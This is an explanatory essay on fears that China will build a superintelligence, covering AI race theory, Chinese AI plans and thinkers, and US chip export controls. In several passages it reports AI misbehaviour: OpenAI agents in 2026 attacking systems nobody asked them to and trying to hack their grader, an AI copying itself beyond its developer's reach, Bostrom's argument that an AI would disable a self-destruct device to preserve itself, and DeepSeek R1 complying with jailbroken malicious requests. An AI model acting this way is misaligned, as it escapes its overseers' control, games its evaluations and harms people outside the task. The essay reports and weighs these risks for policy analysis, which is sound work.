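# Fears of a superintelligence built in China, and the case for doubting them

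## What people fear, and what would have to be true

Many American politicians, AI companies and AI safety researchers worry that China will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some fear that it would serve the Chinese Communist Party. Others fear that a developer in a hurry would release it too early and nobody could control it. Sceptics answer that China is behind, that it is not trying to build one, that some of the people raising the alarm stand to gain from doing so, or that it hardly matters which country builds an uncontrollable machine.

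Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the US company that makes the Claude models, describes one version of the fear in detail. In the worse of its two scenarios, Washington fails to tighten its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies smuggle in American chips or use them remotely in data centres abroad, and they train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. By 2028 their models trail the American ones by only a few months, and Beijing deploys them across the economy and the armed forces faster than the US does. Chinese military hackers gain footholds in critical infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres support a growing part of the world economy. States can also automate repression, which used to require large numbers of human enforcers.

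Politicians put it more starkly. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain" in June 2026, two days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named China getting ahead as the biggest risk of AI. But Anthropic's scenario doesn't require China to get ahead, or even to build a superintelligence. Anthropic's own summary of the scenario has China "even overtaking America", while the scenario itself leaves China slightly behind. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it describes, and the measures it recommends would hold them back. This doesn't justify dismissing the scenario, but it is a reason to examine which facts each part depends on.

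### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A single system could draft a contract, find the fault in a chip design and plan a clinical trial. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese plan to develop it may be less ambitious than the English translation suggests.

Superintelligence is a much higher bar. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster easily, and a superintelligence would outperform people by a similar margin in science, strategy and persuasion too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of field mice. The word also has a newer, bureaucratic meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence"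 instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Beijing's foreign ministry had already said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). An official text about "super intelligence" from that autumn may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as an office chatbot.

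AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Suppose a system does a year's worth of AI research in six months, and the better system it produces does the next year's worth in three. Whoever started slightly earlier would then pull away quickly. A lead large enough to dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. The standard example is an AI that can locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, which would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such an attempt, even by a superintelligence. Still, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chips partly out of a belief that the first country to reach AGI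 would gain irreversible dominance.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have done catastrophic damage. Developers can repair a misaligned system as long as they can still switch it off, and loss of control begins when they can't. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI that copies itself onto servers its developer cannot reach would qualify. So might a government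 handing its budgets and supply lines to AI systems and, after some years, being unable to run them without those systems, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. It depends mainly on the number and quality of their advanced chips. According to one forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's chip output in 2026 will provide 4% of the compute that Nvidia's does. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. One example is R1, from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Users can remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies.

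### Four claims about how China gets there

The boldest claim is that China will build superintelligence before anyone else. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China had started testing its theories of how to achieve AGI first. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. Geopolitical Monitor quotes his remark and then asks what winning would mean. Amodei was more careful in January 2026, calling China the country most likely to surpass the US in AI capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He could believe this and still think it unlikely, since the claim only ranks China above other countries. For China to come first, its developers would have to overtake American companies that have far more compute, and somebody with enough money and chips would have to be trying to build superintelligence, or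 at least something that leads to it.

It takes much less for China to follow soon after the US. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese labs are probably well placed to do so, and the US could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. The outcome depends on whether the gap is long enough for the leader to turn a better model into power over others. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and it wants to extend that to between 12 and 24 months. If an intelligence explosion can make a few months decisive, a close follower gets nothing. If it can't, there will be two superintelligences, and coming first will matter less than talk of a race implies. The Lowy article takes the second view, and its doubts are only about the decisive strategic advantage, not AI itself.

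Another version of the fear is that the US slows down out of caution, China does not, and China overtakes it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes calls for a slowdown for this reason, and that Amodei, who wants one, accepts that slowing too much could let China close the gap. If the American lead is eight months of progress, and American developers work at half speed while Chinese ones keep their pace, the lead is gone after sixteen months. A shorter or milder slowdown would leave some of it. The calculation assumes that Chinese speed does not depend on American speed, which is doubtful if Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. In Anthropic's bad scenario, American labs do not slow down, and the US instead lets China catch up by enforcing chip controls laxly.

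Finally, China might obtain superintelligence by theft or copying. This could involve smuggling chips, training a model on another model's answers (distillation), or stealing the weights, and so the model itself. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood accused DeepSeek of using distillation to create R1, and said that all major US AI companies had made similar accusations against Chinese firms. A developer can only distil a model that already exists and that it can query, so distillation explains how China might stay close behind but not, on its own, how it would take the lead. Stolen weights would bring China nearly level overnight, provided it had the compute to run them.

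### A machine that obeys the Party, and a machine that obeys nobody

Amodei's January 2026 essay lists AI seizing power for itself and autocratic states using AI for repression as separate dangers, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. People often merge the two when arguing about China, although they require almost opposite things to be true.

For a superintelligence to obey the Communist Party, alignment would have to work. Chinese engineers would have to make a system far smarter than themselves do what they intend, probably under time pressure, and the Party leadership, rather than a company or a faction, would have to be giving the instructions. To dominate the world with it, the Party would also need a decisive strategic advantage. The evidence that matters here is about the Party's aims, its control over the developers and the size of any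 lead. Evidence of repression at home is easier to find, and such repression doesn't require superintelligence. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. China could extend such a system even if it stayed in second place. So the fear of AI-driven repression within China is much better founded than the fear of world domination. Open weights are a further complication, because the Party would have no special control over copies of a Chinese model running in other countries.

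A superintelligence would obey nobody only if alignment failed. The evidence here is thinner, and comes from experiments on how AI systems behave, from incidents, and from how careful developers are. The Party's intentions matter only indirectly, through the pressure on Chinese labs and the rules they work under. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that the evidence had grown but was still insufficient to determine whether today's behaviour would scale up to a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, rated such scenarios as weakly plausible but recommended that governments keep monitoring the capabilities that would make them possible.

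Anthropic reports a US government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. This is serious evidence about misuse, but it is little help in judging whether a more capable successor would escape human control, because a model that helps a criminal is doing what a human told it to do. Anthropic also reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results of safety evaluations. That figure is more relevant to loss of control because a lab that doesn't test carefully is less likely to notice misalignment, though some labs may test and not publish.

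The two fears also call for different policies. Developing superintelligence faster protects against a rival's obedient machine but makes an uncontrolled one more likely. Anthropic's solution is a large American lead, which it thinks would keep authoritarian states from setting the terms and leave room for caution. Rendall and colleagues think that pursuing such a lead risks starting a race that erodes caution. They add that if a country uses superintelligence to put itself on top of the international order, the superintelligence might end up there instead.

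### Who "China" is

Most of these claims treat China as one actor with one plan. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian recommends first asking what people mean by AGI and who they mean by China. Her example is "Way to AGI", an online community that claims 8 million members. Of the 129 foreign information sources it recommends, three focus explicitly on AGI. Most of the rest deal with business and investment, and much of the site teaches people to make money from simple chatbots. Someone who treated Chinese mentions of AGI as evidence of a race would count all of this.

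The people with power over Chinese AI don't hold a single view either. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (September 2026) describes several of their views. Xi Jinping wants AI to stay under human control and also considers it decisive for China's ability to compete. The cyberspace regulator has warned in writing that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, counts threats to Communist Party rule among the dangers. Some engineers at the leading Chinese labs consider existential risk a distant concern because they still trail the Americans. Provincial and city governments court AI firms with subsidies and cheap computing, mostly to promote growth.

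Companies' interests can conflict with the leadership's. Xi is pushing for a self-sufficient AI industry, but Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest technology firms, train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Among the start-ups, Qian names only DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) as openly interested in AGI. A founder's ambition to build AGI does not mean that the state has a programme to build it. The Party can override any of these firms, but a ministry's warning does not necessarily change what a start-up trains next month.

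### Three kinds of doubt

Some sceptics doubt that any country is close to building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues take the prospect seriously, but point to the philosopher David Thorstad and the blogger Tom Reed for perhaps the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Others argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao makes the related point, reported by ChinaTechNews, that productivity gains from AI remain concentrated among software developers and data centre operators.

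Progress in 2026 has weakened this position considerably. The makers of the Firefox browser, using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. By September he was describing a drastic acceleration since the summer, driven mainly by AI's growing ability to build its own successors. A sceptic can still argue that chips, factories or slow experiments will halt the process before it reaches superintelligence, but it is much harder to argue that AI cannot do the kind of work an intelligence explosion would involve. This progress does little to resolve the remaining doubts, which depend on evidence about China and about control.

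People who doubt that China will build superintelligence argue either that it can't or that it doesn't intend to. The main reason for thinking it can't is limited compute. As for intent, Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) attributes the race to American companies instead. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. But if an intelligence explosion is possible, a firm that wanted only a profitable AGI might arrive at superintelligence without planning to. Intentions can also change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may help change them.

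Other people accept that superintelligence may be near and that China may build it, but doubt that the country of origin decides the outcome. An interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* says that loss of control would undermine human agency "regardless of which nation develops it". The strength of this argument depends on how likely control is to fail. If no developer can control a superintelligence, the developer's nationality matters mainly because it affects when the system arrives and how carefully it is built, but if control is possible, a great deal depends on who gives the orders. The October review's low estimate of loss of control therefore weakens the argument, and gives people more reason to care whether a superintelligence would obey the Communist Party.

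## 2014 to 2018: a theory of racing and a Chinese national plan

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the idea that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. The idea was not originally about China. Bostrom wrote about competing "projects", which might belong to a company, a government or a handful of researchers.

### Why being first might matter

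Bostrom's argument starts from how fast an AI could improve. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Brundage's review of the book, explains that Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. Effort grows slowly while people do the research. Once the AI itself contributes most of the effort, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, an intelligence explosion follows unless the remaining problems get harder just as fast. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, lists his three speeds for going from human level to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (as little as minutes).

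The value of a lead depends on how long the climb to superintelligence takes. A three-month lead hardly matters if the climb takes thirty years, but if it takes a week, the leader has a superintelligence before the runner-up has started climbing. Bostrom thought a lead of months might be enough even without a fast takeoff, according to a reader's blog summary, *Superintelligence* (2020). He coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the result, which must be enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The argument also depends on the leader keeping its improvements to itself and on rivals doing nothing effective while they still can.

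Brundage collected several early doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so it can't be improved in one place and one project has no obvious way to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI might hit a wall of complexity, and pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. After the progress of 2026, the crossover looks much less hypothetical than it did in 2015. Hanson's objection has held up better, because several companies have stayed close to one another in capability.

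In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. He also thought that others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with taking theirs. He worried instead about an abrupt change that took everyone by surprise.

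Bostrom's argument is stronger when the "project" is a large state. A country with a fifth of world output needs to grow only fourfold to equal everyone else combined, and it has an army to protect its data centres. When one participant suggested that the US could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, Grace answered that the US was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group could hardly have done the same. Another participant doubted that even the US could have, since the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany.

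The most common objection was that progress would be gradual and shared among many projects, as in the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, answered it in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He took "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a one-year lead equals 10 to 100 years of industrial progress, and an army from 1910 would not have lasted long against one from 1990. But the argument holds only if the follower cannot copy the leader's advances. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo concluded that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

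### A model of the race

If being first is worth so much, developers have a reason to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this incentive in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and it names no country.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and one with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

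Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e, so on average it gets s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its average payoff. Undercutting pays if

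s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that sets its safety level s above Δ/e therefore lets the follower overtake it, and a leader that sets s below Δ/e takes unnecessary risks. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster follows four times out of five. With the same lead and e = 0.4, it chooses 0.5. If the leader starts at 0.8, the follower can drop to just under 0.6, win, and expect almost 0.6, whereas conceding would bring it only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and so on, until the leader is at 0.5 and the follower at 0.3, where neither team wanted to be. They stop there because conceding and undercutting are both worth 0.3 to the follower.

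Abandoning all precautions adds one point of capability, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what the follower could gain by doing so. A lead of a given number of months can therefore be large or small, depending on how much time precautions take.

People who want opposite policies towards China could both use this formula. Anthropic argues for a long American lead, which means a larger Δ, while people who want talks with Beijing are trying to reduce enmity, e. These aims can conflict, because measures that hold a rival back may make it more hostile. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the formula can't show which policy is better.

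### What more knowledge and more teams do

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by what information does. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or everybody knows everything. In all three, capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than recklessness. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2:

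| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's strength, because they cannot tell whether they need to take risks. A team that sees a rival close behind knows that it does. Developers can test each other's released models, so American and Chinese companies are now closer to full information (the bottom row) than to none (the top row). But when skill matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% with full information and 78% when each team knows only its own strength.

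More teams usually raise the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams, compared with 2% with two.

The model leaves out a good deal, and its creators list some of the omissions. In the model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, everyone's safety level is known, and the race happens only once. Its creators also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the model to China, because some people do describe permanent rule by the Communist Party as a fate worse than death. In *AI arms race*, a discussion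 on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the model has no government regulator. Another point raised there was that a system may need some safety to work at all, which would limit how much a team could gain by skimping on it.

Two other assumptions matter more for the US and China. The model treats each team's capability as independent, so a follower cannot learn from the leader, steal its work or distil its AI systems. It also assumes that all teams understand the danger and weigh it correctly. A team that considers disaster impossible has no reason to use even a long lead to improve safety. So the model explains how careful people could end up taking terrible risks, but it can't show that any real government or company is in that position.

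### AlphaGo and the Sputnik comparison

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later Beijing published a national plan for AI. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's Chinese business, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the US into its space programme.

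Chinese commentary gives the comparison some support. An article carried by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, described AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as a bombshell that announced a new era of AI. It also reported that investors had put about 20 billion yuan into 107 Chinese AI projects in the first nine months of 2017, 48.6% more than in all of 2016.

But the same article notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, had already made AI one of 11 priority fields in 2015, for use in homes, cars, robots and mobile devices. In May 2016, only two months after the match in Seoul, the government followed this with a three-year plan, translated in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The plan's stated purpose was to carry out the 2015 guidance. AlphaGo did not start Chinese AI policy, and the 2017 plan doesn't mention it, though the match may well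 have made officials more ambitious and money easier to get.

Not everyone in China took AlphaGo as a sign that machines were about to take over. In June 2016 an essay in People's Tribune, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), classed AlphaGo as "weak AI", a tool that could get out of control only in the way an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can.

### What the 2017 plan contains

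The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. Under the plan, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, and some Chinese technologies were to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, Chinese theory, technology and applications were all to be at a world-leading level, and China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center". The target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030, with ten trillion for related industries by 2030.

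In its competitive 2017 plan, the State Council describes AI as a new focus of international competition, seeks a "first-mover advantage", and orders civilian and military researchers to share their results. It also wants to use AI for surveillance and to detect changes in the public's mood in time to preserve "social stability". People worried about AI-driven repression could find official support for their concern in these aims. The State Council also openly acknowledges that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and has far too few top researchers.

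The plan contains no goal of building AGI or superintelligence. Most of it is about applications, such as smart courts, automated pastures, traffic control and elderly care. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, explained the "new generation" in the plan's title in terms of deep learning, cooperation between disciplines and collaboration between people and machines.

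A few passages in the plan come closer to AGI. Under "hybrid and enhanced intelligence", which combines people with machines, one aim is learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A list of research topics includes "data-driven common AI data models and theories", where "common" probably translates the ambiguous 通用. The plan also provides for "large-scale super intelligent computing support environments", but these are supercomputers for AI work. These passages show that officials were willing to pay for research that might lead towards AGI, but they don't amount to a programme to build it, and they are a tiny part of a very long list of goals.

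The passages on safety are similarly broad. The State Council promises "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and wants early warning, research into possible hazards and international cooperation on problems such as "robot alienation". Its priorities are employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It does not address Bostrom's question of whether people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

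### How the plan became a race

The plan does not name the United States, but foreign readers quickly made the connection. An English-language article in the magazine 中国经贸聚焦, *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), described an agenda "to lead the world in AI", potentially surpassing the US. The same year, Vladimir Putin declared that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the American security think tank CNAS, cited Putin's remark and China's 2030 goal close together as signs of a mood that had spread to many capitals. But Putin was talking about world domination, while the State Council had set targets for an industry. Some American defence writers were soon worrying about a Sputnik moment of their own, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

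Bostrom had described a prize worth taking risks for, and Armstrong and colleagues had shown how rivals could drive each other into taking those risks. After the Chinese plan, readers could apply this theory to a real rival, a large authoritarian state with a target date of 2030. But the target was for something much more ordinary than superintelligence. Nothing in the plan suggests that Beijing intended to have superintelligence by 2030, though a reader who combined it with the theory could think so. It was still reasonable to expect that a country with such ambitions, and the money to pursue them, would become a serious competitor in AI, as China did.

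In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early about describing AI development as a race. The two Cambridge researchers wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after China's plan came out. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states such as China were announcing ambitious goals. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative, and thought both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They wanted AI researchers to respond, and looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

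The race model helps explain why words might matter. If Americans come to believe that a Chinese success would be a catastrophe, e rises, and the leader becomes less careful even though neither side's abilities have changed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that race rhetoric could do harm, but they didn't measure its effects. Later researchers tested race stories in survey experiments. The warning also has a limit, because describing the competition more gently won't make it go away if a rival really is close behind and hostile.

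Others doubted that AI would be a two-country race. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted an AI arms race, but not a "faceoff between the United States and China". It argued that AI is software with many uses, more like electricity than a battleship, so there would be many races with many entrants. That view was sensible in 2018, but it fits today's most capable models less well because they need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few countries can get.

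### Superintelligence in Chinese terms

Some Chinese scientists were thinking about superintelligence by 2015, though Americans often argued about China as if nobody there had. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on several leading researchers, calls that assumption "quite silly". One of its examples is Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University. In 2015, before AlphaGo and the plan, he wrote about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human one. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building it, expected it could improve itself recursively, and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people. He admitted that it remained to be seen whether it would be an angel or a devil.

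On 19 July 2017, the day before the plan's release, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017) printed part of a discussion about whether machines would end humanity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had predicted in Beijing that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu Hai, one of the speakers, objected that this would require machines to be conscious, and that intelligence alone was not consciousness. He was confident that people would not let their own creation destroy them.

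The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was less confident. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at the institute that had published the race model, circulated a translation of a long essay by Zhao and summarised it in his newsletter under the title *The Bostrom of China?*. Zhao discusses self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons and how machines may estrange people from one another, but he considers superintelligence a threat to human existence. He sets three conditions for safety. Energy must be practically unlimited, so that people and machines don't have to compete for it. Every system must contain a device that destroys it if it tries to rewrite its own program. And the world needs a new kind of politics he calls *Tianxia*, "all under heaven".

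The device is the weakest of the three. Bostrom had argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, so a superintelligence would look for a way to disable the bomb before changing its program. The engineers would still face the original problem of outwitting something much cleverer than they are.

Zhao also differs from Bostrom on where the danger lies. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book on the subject, explains that Zhao defines superintelligence as self-conscious and thinks it becomes dangerous when it can reflect on its own rules and change them. Bostrom's argument doesn't require consciousness, because a machine without any inner life could still pursue a goal in ways that killed people. Someone who shares Zhao's definition might therefore feel safe for too long while waiting for signs of consciousness.

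*Tianxia* bears most directly on the race. Zhou describes it as a political order for the whole world that belongs to no single country and has the authority to stop anyone's high-risk behaviour. This resembles what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rivals. In Bostrom's scenario the winner of the race becomes the singleton, whereas Zhao wants politics to create it before the technology arrives and isn't asking China to win. At least in these accounts, he doesn't explain how rival powers would be persuaded to accept such an authority or who would run it, and foreign governments might well suspect that Beijing would.

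Zhao's essay is good evidence that a prominent Chinese thinker took superintelligence seriously. It is weak evidence of the government's intentions, since there is no sign that he influenced the plan. Zhao did not come to think he had solved the problem. He wrote in a recommendation of a colleague's book on superintelligence, published on a Fudan University page (2026), that every proposed response had shortcomings and might prove ineffective.

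## 2019 to 2024: from a rival in AI to a reason for a crash programme

A year after China published its plan, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it on what AI meant for American security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission from 2019 to 2021. According to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), the 15 commissioners also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, whose companies could expect to gain from federal spending on AI. In their final report, the commissioners warned that China might overtake the US as the world leader in AI within a decade.

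Schmidt and his vice chair, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, signed the covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They considered China America's equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. They feared AI-powered cyberattacks, disinformation, cheap drones turned into "smart weapons", and the spread of Chinese surveillance methods to other countries. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and asked for $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories.

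Superintelligence was barely part of the discussion. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a short introduction to the technology, lists "more general artificial intelligence" last among five research frontiers. The commissioners remark that AI's skills so far are narrow and deep, unlike people's. But they admit that forecasting is difficult, and that five years earlier few people would have predicted software that could write almost like a human.

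A country can lose a contest over ordinary AI slowly, one industry or weapon at a time, and can recover. The commission's advice reflected this. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported that the commissioners thought the US could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology. But they wanted to hold China back in chips. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reported their proposals that the US, Japan and the Netherlands should normally refuse to sell China advanced chipmaking tools, and that official policy should be to keep Chinese chips two generations behind American ones.

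### The October 2022 chip controls

The Biden administration soon went further. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, addressed the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022), he rejected the old "sliding scale", under which the US tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them. He also pointed to Russia as proof that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as protect secrets. After Western countries restricted its imports, Russia had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

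The new rules came three weeks later, on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, added certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to its control list. It also required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and extended the rules to some products made outside the US. Without that extension, Chinese buyers could have bought from foreign suppliers that use American technology.

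The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons for the controls: weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), likewise stressed chips "used in military applications". In a statement that Converge Digest reprinted, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. So the case for the controls included the date from the 2017 plan, but not AGI. Sullivan did not mention AGI or superintelligence in his speech either.

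Some officials may still have had superintelligence in mind, as Transformer's account of their motives suggests, but the published reasons are enough to explain the controls. People worried about missiles and people worried about superintelligence would both have reason to seek the largest possible lead. Sullivan later told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the administration's approach had been to compete hard while using intensive diplomacy to prevent a conflict. He said this approach could survive even the arrival of very powerful AI, which is very different from believing that coming second would be disastrous.

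The first version of the controls stopped Nvidia from selling China its best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with each other slowly enough to fall below the limit. For about a year, until Washington closed this gap in October 2023, Chinese developers could legally buy chips that were nearly as good as the banned ones.

### What CSET counted

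While officials talked about weapons and surveillance, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were looking for Chinese work on more general AI. The lead researcher, William Hannas, had been the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected the term AGI as too closely tied to human intelligence. They preferred "general AI", meaning broadly capable software that works autonomously in unfamiliar situations, and thought the Chinese term 通用人工智能 fitted this meaning better.

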